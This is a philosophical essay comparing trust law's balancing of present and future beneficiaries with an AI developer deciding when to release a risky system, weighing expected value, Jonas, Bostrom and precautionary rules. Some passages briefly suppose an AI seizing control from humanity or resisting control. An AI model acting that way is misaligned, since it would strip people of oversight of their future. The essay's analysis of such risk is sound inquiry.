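# Whether balancing between present and future beneficiaries survives when the long future can be destroyed

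## What does a trustee balance, and which losses would end the balancing?

In a trust, one person, the trustee, holds and manages property for others, the beneficiaries. The settlor puts the property into the trust, and a deed or will sets out the terms. Many trusts give some beneficiaries what the property yields now and give others what remains of it later. English and American courts have dealt with the conflict between these two groups since the nineteenth century, and it is now settled that the trustee owes a duty to both and must be fair between them.

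Whoever controls advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on behalf of other people, and must decide when and how to release its benefits, may face a similar conflict. This section calls that person or organisation a steward. Releasing a powerful system early could bring better medicine and higher incomes to people alive today. But if the system could not be controlled, it could also kill everyone or leave people permanently without a say in their own future. A trustee who gets the balance wrong leaves one group poorer than it should have been, while a steward who gets it wrong might leave no beneficiaries alive. The question is whether a steward should still balance present and future interests or simply put safety first.

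### A widow, her grandchildren and a million pounds

In an invented example, a man leaves £1 million in trust. His widow, the income beneficiary, gets the income for life, and his grandchildren, the remainder beneficiaries, get the capital when she dies. The trustee could buy bonds that pay 5% a year and never grow. The widow would then get £50,000 a year, and if she lives another twenty years, the grandchildren would get £1 million, which inflation of 3% a year would have cut to about £554,000 in today's money. Or the trustee could buy shares that pay 2% a year and grow by 5%. The widow would then start on £20,000 a year, and the grandchildren would get about £2.65 million before adjusting for inflation. Splitting the money equally between bonds and shares would give her £35,000 in the first year and them about £1.83 million, again before inflation.

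Trustees face this choice all the time. CALI's *Duty of Impartiality*, a chapter in an American law casebook, describes it as a choice between property that pays an income without appreciating and property that appreciates while paying little. But current and remainder beneficiaries do not always want what this example suggests. The law firm Stimmel Law describes a case closer to the AI one, in which remainder beneficiaries, who receive no income anyway, fear a fall in the market and accuse the trustee of taking too much risk.

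Section 803 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted in some form, addresses conflicts between beneficiaries. Under the Maine Legislature's *Impartiality*, a trustee with two or more beneficiaries must act impartially in investing, managing and distributing the property, "giving due regard to the beneficiaries' respective interests". The Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Section 7773* (2019) makes explicit that due regard doesn't require equal treatment, only equitable treatment in light of the trust's purposes. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Impartiality*, the test also includes any sign that the settlor meant to favour someone.

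Section 79 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute publishes for judges and lawyers, says the same. Cham (2018), in *Trust Administration in Illinois*, quotes a comment in which its drafters call it "overly simplistic, and therefore misleading" to equate impartiality with equality. Halbach (1999), the Restatement's chief drafter, explains why in *Significant Trends in Trust Law*. The trustee has to balance the interests as the settlor would have wanted, and settlors often want a surviving spouse to come before the descendants. The duty rules out the trustee's own favouritism and neglect. In the passage that Cham quotes, the drafters forbid a trustee to overlook some beneficiaries because others have more access to the trustee or are more aggressive.

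### Scales and predictions

An English case shows how much uncertainty a trustee can face and still carry out this duty. William Nestle died in 1922, leaving a bank as trustee of about £50,000. His widow was to have an annuity, his two sons the income, and his grandchildren the capital. By 1986 his only grandchild, Georgina Nestle, had become entitled to the remaining fund of £269,203. Prices had risen twentyfold since 1922, so the fund would have needed to reach £1 million just to keep its value. She sued, arguing that a competent trustee who properly balanced income and capital would have left her well over £1 million.

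The trial judge, Hoffmann J, rejected her claim in 1988. Lawyers had traditionally said that a trustee must hold the scales equally between the two kinds of beneficiary. Hoffmann J preferred to say that a trustee must act "fairly", because scales suggest known quantities, whereas an investor deals in predictions. In the England and Wales Court of Appeal, in *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), Dillon LJ noted this preference and found it unnecessary to decide whether it changed anything. Staughton LJ saw no significant difference between acting fairly and acting impartially. He also warned against judging the bank with hindsight, and he thought a trustee could give some preference to an income beneficiary who was living in penury if the remainder beneficiary was already rich.

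The judges criticised the bank for never having understood how widely the will allowed it to invest, and Staughton LJ saw little sign that anyone had reviewed the holdings regularly before 1959. Miss Nestle still lost, because she could not prove that a breach of trust had cost her money.

Hoffmann J's remark bears on an obvious objection to treating an AI steward as a kind of trustee, that nobody knows the odds. Not knowing the odds does not by itself end balancing. Trustees in 1922 didn't know them either. Trustees have always had to be fair about returns they could only guess at, and courts ask whether the guess was reasonable at the time. If something about AI does end balancing, it must be the kind of loss at stake.

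### What balancing takes for granted

The most basic assumption is that some capital will survive. The casebook chapter from CALI reprints a New Jersey judgment of 1945, *Pennsylvania Company v. Gilmore*, in which both sides accepted an older Restatement rule that a trustee need not endanger the capital to produce a large income, and must not sacrifice income merely to make the capital grow. The trustee wanted to know whether to sell tax-free bonds at a profit of about $212,000. The gain would have gone to capital, for the benefit of five great-grandchildren who might never inherit. The settlor's widow, aged 87, stood to lose 58% of her after-tax income from the trust, by her lawyers' estimate, and his daughter 46%. The judge noted a general agreement that the sale would not endanger the capital, so the dispute was only about who should bear the cost.

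Safety of capital is a default and settlors can override it. Cham cites *Dial v. Dial*, an Illinois case of 1941 about a man who had left land in trust for the care of his disabled daughter, and afterwards to his son. The state's supreme court held that her care could use up the whole estate. A trust can therefore lawfully end with nothing in it. But the son in that case lost an inheritance and nothing else. (Separate legal rules forbid the holder of a temporary interest to destroy the estate.)

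Trustees also assume that someone will be there to take the capital. Careful settlors plan for one branch of a family dying out. William Nestle's will provided that if one son had no children, his share would pass to the other son's line. Georgina Nestle's uncle had no children, so she came to own both halves. Lawyers have rules for gifts to people who are never born, and under each rule the property goes to somebody else.

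A trustee can also repair an imbalance after it has arisen. *In re the Trusts Under the Will of Helyn W. Kline*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 2024, concerned a trustee who had invested for growth. The capital had done very well, but the income had not kept up, and in 2021 income was about 2% of the fund. The trustee could have switched to investments with a higher yield, but that would have meant capital gains tax and weaker long-term returns. Instead, he moved money from capital to income and paid the income beneficiary $90,000, about 3.2% of the fund's average value over three years. One of her sons, who stood to inherit the capital, objected, but the court upheld the transfer. Because one side had gained more than its share, the trustee could compensate the other from the same fund.

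When the trust fund itself is short, a trustee may have to pay. Dillon LJ said in *Nestle* that the bank would have owed the trust fair compensation if it had kept the whole annuity fund out of shares for 38 years. In *Jackson v. Jackson* (2024), two remainder beneficiaries asked the Vermont Superior Court to remove their father as trustee and order repayment from his own assets. He had used more than $16 million of trust money to build an inn that did not cover its running costs.

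All of this depends on a court still sitting when the mistake comes to light, and on a claimant to bring the case. Georgina Nestle complained about decisions going back to 1922, twenty years before her birth. Courts do not even require the claimant to have been born. In a case the Court of Appeal for Ontario heard in 2012, an official called the Children's Lawyer appealed on behalf of the "minor, unborn and unascertained beneficiaries" of a family trust. In *Gilmore*, the court appointed a guardian and a lawyer for the five great-grandchildren.

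### From the trustee to the steward

In this analogy, the steward is the trustee, people who would gain from AI soon are the income beneficiaries, and future generations are the remainder beneficiaries. The trust property is harder to identify. The closest match is humanity's prospects, meaning people's continued existence and their ability to shape what happens to them.

The comparison is loose in several places. A trustee who is unsure how far to favour the widow can read the will, and even a judge who rewrites a trust looks for the settlor's wishes. According to the Kansas Judicial Council's edition of the Uniform Trust Code, a court may correct a mistaken term only on clear and convincing evidence of what the settlor intended. A steward has no settlor or deed to consult, so how far to favour the present is an ethical question that no text settles. Endowed charities are a closer parallel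 than family trusts because their trustees, as Halbach notes, must also weigh present interests against future ones, often with no named heirs on the future side. But a charity has stated purposes, and a state attorney general can go to court to enforce them.

No court hears claims against an AI developer on behalf of the unborn the way the Ontario court heard the Children's Lawyer. The Restatement's warning about access applies especially strongly here, because people alive now can buy products, vote, complain and sue, and people who may live in 2300 cannot. The steward's own position is also doubtful, because it may not have been appointed by anyone and may profit from an early release, a conflict of interest that a trustee's duty of loyalty exists to prevent.

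The conflict is milder in the AI case than in a family trust, because the present beneficiaries could also lose from a catastrophe. The widow will never receive the capital, so she has no financial stake in its value after her death. Early release of AI might cure a forty-year-old woman's illness, but a catastrophe would take the forty or fifty years she could otherwise expect, so even a steward who cared only about the living would have some reason for caution.

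### Extinction and disempowerment

The losses that threaten balancing are called existential catastrophes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) uses a definition of existential risk that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, which for human beings means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future.

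People can therefore survive an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of an AI that takes control from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans as humans have conserved giant pandas. Another of their examples is a worldwide totalitarian regime that never ends. The panda case is a form of permanent disempowerment, a lasting loss of human control over the future that people may survive. Permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe overlap, but they are not the same. If people lost control for good to something that treated them well and made good use of the future, the loss might not be drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

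Suppose a stranger seizes the family trust's £1 million and no court can ever remove him. The widow and the grandchildren are alive, and the fund still exists. He may pay them generously, pay them nothing, or pay them well for ten years and then stop, because they no longer have any claim on him. Balancing takes for granted the property and the people, which remain, but also repair and correction, which are gone.

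Extinction removes the income beneficiaries, the remainder beneficiaries, the steward and the judge along with the assets. If the bank had lost all the Nestle money, Georgina Nestle would still have had her own earnings and a right to sue. In *Kline*, the side that gained too much from the decision could pay the other back, but after extinction neither side exists. No one receives any benefits beyond those people enjoyed before the catastrophe.

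Disempowerment comes in degrees, in several respects. People might lose control of military force but keep their local government. They might hand over control willingly or have it taken from them. Most importantly, whoever or whatever ends up in charge might use its power well or badly. MacAskill and Assadi make this last point about a dictator at the head of a permanently stable world regime. Depending on what the dictator wanted, the resulting society could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best. They also quote Bostrom, who called extinction "quite dichotomous". Extinction leaves no later human generations whose lives could go somewhat worse than they should have, although one extinction can come later or involve more suffering than another, and some other intelligent species might in principle evolve afterwards.

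A steward can sensibly ask how much people would lose through disempowerment, and so weigh a mild loss against a large benefit, much as a trustee does. But the size of the loss from extinction is close to fixed, so the steward can influence only the probability of extinction.

### Two per cent now or one per cent later

Suppose a steward has an AI system ready, and releasing it now carries a 2% chance of existential catastrophe. Spending five years on safety work first would cut the chance to 1%, but people would go without five years of medical and economic gains. For simplicity, assume that nobody else will release a similar system in the meantime, and that the benefits will be just as good after the delay.

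The standard way to compare risky options is by expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Let V be the value of the future if no catastrophe happens and the gains arrive five years late. Let G be the extra value of having them now, and count a catastrophe as zero. Releasing now is then worth 0.98 × (V + G), and waiting is worth 0.99 × V. Waiting has the higher expected value when V is more than 98 times G.

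If V is 50 times G, releasing now scores 49.98 and waiting scores 49.5, so the steward should release. If V is 1,000 times G, releasing now scores 980.98 and waiting scores 990, so the steward should wait. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but the answer changes with how much the future is worth compared with five years of benefits. That depends heavily on whether V includes people who have not been born.

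MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action into two parts. Existential impact is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value of the future under the alternative. Trajectory impact is the change in how good the future is if catastrophe does not happen, multiplied by the chance that it does not. Compared with releasing now, waiting has an existential impact of 0.01 × (V + G) and a trajectory impact of −0.99 × G. When V is 1,000 times G, waiting gains 10.01G and loses 0.99G.

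Counting every catastrophe as zero ignores the difference between extinction and disempowerment. Suppose half of the risk, both before and after the delay, is of extinction, and half is of a disempowerment that preserves 40% of the future's value. Releasing now is worth 0.984 × (V + G), and waiting is worth 0.992 × V. Waiting is better only when V is more than 123 times G, compared with 98 times when every catastrophe counts as zero. On this way of counting, a steward who expects people to survive a loss of control in tolerable conditions has a weaker reason to delay than one who expects them to die.

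Expected value can also make the risk look more like an ordinary investment risk than it is. If the catastrophe is extinction, each percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths in a population of about eight billion, but the actual outcome would be either everyone's death or no deaths at all. A trustee can rely on averages because the trust holds many investments. Under the modern American rule on prudent investing, as Halbach sets it out, courts judge each holding as part of the whole portfolio and trustees have a duty to diversify, so a bad year for bank shares need not ruin the fund. A steward cannot diversify against extinction, because every other asset would be lost too.

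## What is the case for putting safety first whatever the benefits?

By expected value, a steward who values the whole future at only 50 times five years of early benefits should release an AI system that carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, even though waiting would halve the risk. Someone who believes in putting safety first will object that the steward should not have done this calculation at all, but "safety first" can mean at least four things, and three of them allow it.

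### Four meanings of "safety first"

Under absolute priority, the strictest position, any reduction in the chance of catastrophe outweighs any amount of other benefit, and benefits matter only when two options are equally safe. Philosophers call this kind of ranking lexical because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then, only if those match, by the second. The steward waits the five years, and would do so even if the delay cut the risk only from 2% to 1.999999%, or if early release would cure every cancer.

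A steward can instead give safety a very large but finite weight. The calculation stays the same, but V, the value of the future, is very large. If V is a million times G, the value of having the benefits five years early, waiting is usually much better. But if the delay cut the risk by less than about one in a million, the lost benefits would outweigh the extra safety, and the steward should release.

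A risk threshold forbids the steward from acting above a certain probability of catastrophe and lets the steward weigh the benefits below it. With a threshold of 1.5%, the steward may not release now but may release after the delay. With a threshold of 5%, both options are allowed, so the steward goes back to comparing V with G. With a threshold of 0.1%, the steward may not release even after five years of safety work.

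Safety as a tie-breaker is the weakest of the four. The steward does the ordinary sum and chooses the safer option only if the results are equal or too close to distinguish. If V is exactly 98 times G, both options score 97.02 and the steward waits, but if V is 50 times G, the steward releases.

These claims are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same decision. If V is 1,000 times G and the threshold is 1.5%, all four stewards wait. The stewards disagree when the benefits are very large or the extra safety is very small. Only absolute priority implies that no benefit can justify any extra risk, so an argument for it has to show more than that survival matters enormously.

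### Staking what one does not own

The philosopher Hans Jonas came closest to making this case. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he observed that earlier moral thinkers could take humanity's existence for granted because nobody had the power to end it until modern technology. He proposed a new imperative, aimed more at public policy than at private conduct: people should act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

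His later book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, has a section on the element of wager in human action. The Claremont Review of Books quotes his rule that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole".

Hans Jonas argues that a person may gamble only with what belongs to him or what its owners have agreed to risk. Humanity's existence and essence belong to no individual, company or generation, and most of the people with an interest in them have not been born and cannot agree to anything. Releasing a technology that might end humanity is a gamble with the whole of it, so nobody may release it. The ban is absolute because the argument doesn't depend on the odds or the size of the benefit. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Guillaume, 2019) contrasts Jonas's view, that the mere possibility of the worst case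 is enough to forbid the gamble, with the ordinary precautionary principle, under which governments adjust their measures as the science improves and take cost into account.

The word "essence" extends the ban beyond extinction. In 1972 Jonas already worried about drugs to make schoolchildren learn and electrodes to pacify aggressive people, which he thought would turn responsible subjects into "programmed behavior systems". An AI that kept people the way we keep giant pandas would preserve humanity's existence but destroy its essence. A steward who follows Jonas therefore cannot treat that kind of disempowerment as a partial loss, as in the earlier sum, where disempowered people kept 40% of the future's value.

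Jonas thought of this as a kind of trusteeship. According to *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung* (Theis, 2019), he described man as early as 1961 as the mortal trustee of an immortal cause, meaning a divine one. The trustee in *Gilmore* could not endanger the capital to produce a larger income. Likewise, Jonas's living generation may use what it holds but may not risk losing it for good. Georgina Nestle could sue the bank, but the unborn have no such recourse against us. Jonas wrote that they have no lobby, and that when they can complain, "we, the culprits, will no longer be there".

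But Jonas asks for more than trust law does. A settlor can let the trustee spend everything, as the father in *Dial* did for his disabled daughter, and adult beneficiaries can often agree among themselves to end a trust. No one can waive Jonas's duty, because even if everyone alive today voted to take the gamble, they would be risking something that was not theirs.

A trustee looks after whatever grandchildren there turn out to be, but has no duty to see that any are born. By contrast, Jonas's first commandment, in a passage quoted in Chernilo's *Responsibility* (2017), is that there should be human beings at all. In the same passage, Jonas puts keeping open what people might become ahead of any particular picture of how they should live. *The Threat of Extinction and the Value of Humanity* (2024), a conference paper that rereads Jonas in the light of AI, points out that this duty rests on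 responsibility, which includes a responsibility to see that the human race continues, rather than on an intuition that people ought to create more happy people. Jonas even said that humanity ought to go on if unhappiness persistently outweighed happiness. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the disputed claim that extra happy lives make the world better.

The ban does need some other foundation, and Jonas admitted that this was hard to supply. He conceded that there is no contradiction in making people happy now by means that prevent later people from existing, and he thought only metaphysics could show what was wrong with it. As Chernilo explains, Jonas argued that every living thing strives to stay alive, so nature already contains things of value, and that human beings must take responsibility for them because only they can. Guillaume finds this close to tautology and doubts that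 Jonas ever established the metaphysics he needed. A steward could accept the ban without the metaphysics, but the ban would then rest entirely on the point about ownership.

The rule that we may not risk what we don't own is too strong as a general rule. Trustees risk other people's property when they invest it, and are legally required only to be prudent. A bus driver with forty passengers risks their lives on every journey. Not owning what is at stake seems to create a duty of care, which is compatible with taking some risks.

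Jonas can reply that he bans only total stakes. A trustee may risk money on one holding, but may not bet the whole fund. This is a better argument, since a steward cannot diversify against extinction, but it leaves open how small a chance of losing everything counts as a total stake. If any chance counts, Jonas's prohibition rules out both options in the example, because waiting five years only lowers the risk from 2% to 1%. Absolute priority at least ranks the options, and favours the 1% gamble.

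Jonas also seems to have had improvements to life in mind, rather than the saving of lives. TheCollector's *Hans Jonas on Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports his view that the promise of a better life cannot justify total stakes, and that people who take them act more from arrogance than from necessity. The charge of arrogance is fair against someone who risks everyone's life to make rich people richer, but it fits less well when the aim is to cure a child who will otherwise die. Jonas regarded the relief of patients as a proper aim of medicine, but he doubted that ending death would be good. He argued in 1972 that if people stopped dying, they would also have to stop having children, and the world would lose people who see it for the first time. A steward who does not share his doubts about longer lives has more benefits to weigh against the ban on total stakes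 than Jonas did.

### Necessary for everything else

Jonas called the continued existence of human beings "the very premise of all obligation". The phrase suggests a simpler argument than his own, one that relies on neither ownership nor metaphysics. Patients have to be alive to benefit from a cure, and future people have to exist to inherit anything, so every beneficiary's other interests depend on human survival. Whatever is necessary for all other goods outweighs any amount of them, so survival outweighs any amount of other benefit.

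The claim about dependence is nearly true, since most interests depend on humanity's survival and many also depend on people keeping some control over their lives. There are exceptions. A forty-year-old woman needs humanity to survive for as long as she does, but her medical treatment does not depend on anyone being alive in 2300. Even where the claim holds, it does not follow that something necessary for all other benefits outweighs any amount of them.

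A person's own life is necessary for everything she will ever enjoy. Suppose she drives across town to have dinner with friends, and the drive has a one-in-five-million chance of killing her. If her life being necessary meant that no number of dinners could outweigh any increase in her chance of dying, she would be making a mistake. Yet almost everyone takes risks like this. People climb mountains, have operations to fix a painful knee, and take jobs on roofs and fishing boats because the pay is better. Some of them misjudge the odds, but it is hard to believe that all of them would be wrong to take the risk however small it was.

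If losing one thing means losing everything that depends on it, that shows only that it is worth at least as much as all of those things together. Avoiding a 1% chance of losing it is worth about 1% of that total, which may be vast but can still be weighed against other benefits. The expected-value sum already includes this dependence, because it multiplies both the early benefits and the rest of the future by the chance that no catastrophe happens. The steward should still release whenever V is less than 98 times G.

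Unlike the steward, the diner risks her own life by her own choice. This difference matters, but it returns us to Jonas's point about ownership and doesn't by itself make the argument from necessity work. Parents put their children at some risk when they drive them to the beach. Governments build roads on which they know some people will die, and set the speed limit higher than the one that would save the most lives.

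A defender might also say that when one person dies, her friends, children and unfinished work remain, whereas extinction leaves nothing. That is a reason to value humanity's survival far more than any individual's, but a loss isn't infinitely bad just because it is total. Dying would end all of the diner's future enjoyment, and she can still reasonably risk death for a dinner.

Another problem follows from the argument's premise that survival matters because other interests depend on it. A policy that gave up all those interests to make survival slightly more likely would defeat its own purpose. Jonas avoids this problem because he thinks humanity should exist whether or not its members are happy, but anyone who values survival for what it makes possible cannot give that answer.

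Still, because other goods depend on survival, it usually makes sense for the steward to secure survival first when they can postpone a benefit but cannot undo a catastrophe. Patients who live another five years can have the new medicine then, having lost only five years of its use, but nobody can have it after an extinction. The strength of this reason depends on how many patients will die during the delay, so the steward must again compare quantities.

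### Guarding against the worst case

Hoffmann J did not think that an investor's reliance on predictions was a reason to abandon the duty to be fair. Some philosophers think ignorance does change how people should choose when the worst case is terrible. They have tried to turn this idea into a precise form of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has proved it likely.

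One candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates what can go wrong with an example in which one option yields 7 or 6, depending on events, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, because 6 is better than 5. But if each option has a 99% chance of its better result, the averages are 6.99 and 14.9, and it would be absurd to give up so much to guard against the loss of a single unit.

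In a 2006 paper, Stephen Gardiner therefore limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions. He drew them from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin to work out which principles of justice people would choose without knowing their place in society. The probabilities must be unknown or extremely unreliable. The people choosing must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the safe option guarantees. The options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat must be realistic. Gardiner called the result the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle and gave buying insurance as an everyday example. When all four conditions hold, giving up the extra gains is hardly a sacrifice, so there is little to weigh against safety.

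To see whether AI qualifies, suppose the steward has a safe option, which is never to release the system and to let life continue much as it is. The probabilities are unreliable because nobody has a record of earlier systems of this kind from which to count catastrophes. A steward who trusted the figures of 2% and 1% would not need Gardiner's principle, but such figures are usually informed guesses.

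Without probabilities, it is harder to settle whether the threat is realistic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Resnik, another writer on precaution, counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, based for example on analogy, precedent or explanatory power. TheCollector recounts that in March 2023 the technologists Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter asking whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. Signatures are weak evidence, but arguments about how a highly capable system might come to resist control are at least the kind Resnik asks for, so a steward can reasonably treat the threat as credible.

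Extinction is plainly unacceptable, and many forms of disempowerment would be too. But as Rawls saw, the guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, and whether it is depends on the person. Here the minimum is life without advanced AI, which is tolerable for a healthy person in a rich country but means death within the year for someone with a year to live.

The same person shows why AI fails the requirement that people care little about the extra gains. Some of the promised gains meet that requirement, since few people would miss a slightly better film recommendation and an extra £1,000 means little to a millionaire. But AI could also save lives. About 60 million people die each year, so if early release prevented one death in a hundred over five years, it would save 3 million people, and no trustee could say the beneficiaries cared little about that. That is far fewer than the 80 million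 expected deaths from each percentage point of extinction risk, so the steward may well be right to wait. But the steward has reached that answer by comparing death tolls, and the comparison could favour early release if the medicine were good enough or the extra risk small enough.

The economist Jonathan Aldred has suggested a different reading of the requirement that people care little about the gains. According to the encyclopedia, he takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gains could outweigh them. This reading would let the principle apply to AI, but only by assuming what the argument was meant to prove. It is also odd when there are deaths on both sides. Someone who thinks that deaths in a catastrophe cannot be compared with deaths from cancer needs to explain the difference. The natural explanation is that a catastrophe would also destroy the whole future, which is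 a point about how much would be lost.

Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, raise a related objection to the way the philosopher Henry Shue applies Rawls's reasoning to global warming. In Rawls's thought experiment, one chooser faces two well-defined options, and the safe one has an acceptable worst case. Climate policy involves many choosers, no one knows in detail how a carbon-free energy system would work, and the protective measures may carry serious risks themselves. They argue that such a precautionary principle is useful only where people can avoid the catastrophe at relatively low cost, and that in other cases people have to weigh the risks and benefits of their options.

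The AI example is simpler than climate policy because it has a single steward and two clear options. But waiting five years still leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, so both options have the same worst case and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Gardiner's principle supports putting safety first when the steward can avoid the danger altogether and would lose little by doing so. A company deciding whether to drop a risky feature that adds little to its profits could be in that position.

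Another rule for choosing without probabilities, minimax regret, takes account of the benefits people would miss. Regret is how much worse off the chooser ends up than if they had picked the best option for the circumstances, and the chooser picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose again that the steward can avoid the danger by never releasing the system, and now let G stand for everything that release would add. Holding the system back means a regret of G if it would have been safe, and releasing it means a regret of V if it is fatal, so the steward should hold it back whenever V is greater than G. This is more cautious than maximising expected value, which might favour release at low odds of disaster, but the steward still has to compare the value of the future with the value of the benefits.

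### Ten million years for one percentage point

Even if safety has only a finite weight, that weight could be so large that we would almost always make the same choices as if safety had absolute priority. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) gives the best-known argument for a weight that large.

He began with what looks like an argument for speed. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion stars, and supposed that ten billion people could live around each. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. It seems to follow that anyone who wants as much well-being as possible should hurry.

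Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should take priority over avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. By his calculation, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

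A simplified calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose a settled future would last a billion years and produce the same value each year. One per cent of its value then equals ten million years' worth. The number of people cancels out because a year lost to delay contains as many lives as a year lost to extinction. Only the length of the future relative to the delay matters.

At the same exchange rate, a five-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than five parts in a billion. In the running example, waiting cuts the risk by one percentage point, which is two million times as much, so a steward who accepts this calculation would wait. But if five more years of work would cut the risk by only one part in a billion, the same steward should release the system, while a steward who gives safety absolute priority would keep waiting.

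Bostrom told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", and he wrote that even the slightest effect on the chance of eventually settling space outweighs any effect on the date of settlement. On the simplified figures, that is an exaggeration, because reducing the risk by one part in a trillion would justify a delay of only about nine hours. The exaggeration does little harm when the change in risk is as large as a percentage point, but it could mislead a steward deciding whether to spend another decade on a barely measurable improvement.

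The weight also depends on moral assumptions that Bostrom stated. The calculation adds up the well-being of everyone who might ever live, without greatly discounting later lives. He accepted that people who care only about those already alive might have to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age.

Bostrom also turned this priority into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", which he introduced in 2002 and returned to in 2013. *Beyond Existential Risk* restates it as the rule that anyone pursuing the impartial good should seek to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Taken literally, this seems to give safety absolute priority, since a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe beats a 98% chance whatever the benefits of early release.

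But Maxipok is a shortcut, and what justifies it is the enormous value of the future in the underlying sum. It saves the steward the trouble of estimating G when V is so much larger that G could not change the answer. In the case where five years of delay would remove one part in a billion of risk, the shortcut and the sum disagree, and a steward who adopted the rule because of the sum should then follow the sum. (MacAskill and Assadi reject Maxipok even as a rule of thumb, because they think futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously in value.)

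Maxipok applies only to promoting the impartial good. A trustee's job is to fulfil her duties to particular people, including a widow who needs an income this year, rather than to do the most good for the world. Similarly, a steward who has promised a treatment to particular patients may have obligations to them that Maxipok was never meant to cover.

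## Can absolute priority guide a choice when every option carries some risk?

A steward who gives safety absolute priority still has to choose when the only options are a 2% chance of catastrophe now and a 1% chance in five years. The simplest way to build absolute priority into a calculation is to treat catastrophe as infinitely bad. But an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the two options come out equally bad and the steward may pick either.

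Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* illustrates the problem with a doctor who can save a dying patient with any of three medicines. The chances of a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. The doctor should obviously give the safest medicine, but if death is infinitely bad, all three medicines count as equally bad.

### Two scores for every outcome

In 2021 the philosophers Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches proposed a rule that gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority without treating catastrophe as infinitely bad. As Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) explain in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, the rule gives every outcome two scores. The first is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't, and the second measures ordinary costs and benefits. The chooser picks the option with the highest expected first score and uses the second score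 only to break a tie.

Stefánsson (2024) points out in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that the expected value of the first score is minus the probability of catastrophe, since the score can only be −1 or 0. The chooser therefore takes the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe, whatever its second score. Releasing the AI system now scores −0.02 and waiting scores −0.01, so the steward waits. The value of having the benefits five years early, G, counts only toward the second score, so it doesn't affect the choice.

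Absolute priority for safety is incompatible with continuity, an assumption of standard decision theory. Suppose someone prefers life with advanced AI to life without it, and life without it to extinction. Continuity implies that some gamble between life with advanced AI and extinction, perhaps one with a tiny chance of extinction, is exactly as good for that person as life without advanced AI. Someone who gives safety absolute priority denies that any such gamble exists.

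So the rule does guide the choice, but the steward has to choose again after five years. Suppose that every five years of safety work halves the remaining risk but means losing another G of benefits, and that the future, V, is worth 1,000 times G, as before.

| Years of waiting | Chance of catastrophe on release | Expected value, in units of G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 980.98 |
| 5 | 1% | 990.00 |
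| 10 | 0.5% | 994.01 |
| 15 | 0.25% | 995.51 |
| 20 | 0.125% | 995.75 |
| 25 | 0.0625% | 995.38 |

A steward who maximises expected value releases the system after twenty years. A steward who follows the two-score rule is still waiting after a century, when the risk has fallen to about one in 52 million, because another five years would halve it again. This steward may release the system only when waiting longer would not lower the risk at all. That might happen if safety research stalled completely, but as long as the research makes any progress, nobody gets the benefits.

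### No risk, any risk or a limit

Perhaps the steward should apply absolute priority only to risks that are large enough. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, examined this idea for every theory on which some reasons outweigh any quantity of others. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith had raised the problem of risk in 2006 against moral theories with absolute prohibitions. Such theories are clear about acts that will certainly break a prohibition, but most acts only might break it. Huemer thinks a defender has three answers, and that each fails.

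A defender of absolute priority could forbid every act that has any chance of breaking the prohibition. Huemer points out that almost every act has some chance of breaking a forgotten promise, so an absolute duty to keep promises would make almost every act wrong. Both of the steward's options carry some risk of catastrophe, so both would be wrong. Bartha and DesRoches avoid this result because their rule only compares options, and the least risky one is always permissible.

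At the other extreme, a prohibition that applied only when catastrophe was certain would never apply, because no release is certain to end in catastrophe. Even a 99% chance of extinction would then be acceptable for a large enough number of cures.

The remaining answer is a limit between the two. Suppose the steward may not go above a 1.5% chance of catastrophe and has two systems, one for designing drugs and one for running factories, each with an independent 1% chance of causing catastrophe. The steward may release either system whether or not the other is released. But releasing both carries a 1.99% risk (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), which is over the limit. This violates a principle that Huemer calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong, under which doing both of two acts is appropriate if each is appropriate whatever happens with the other.

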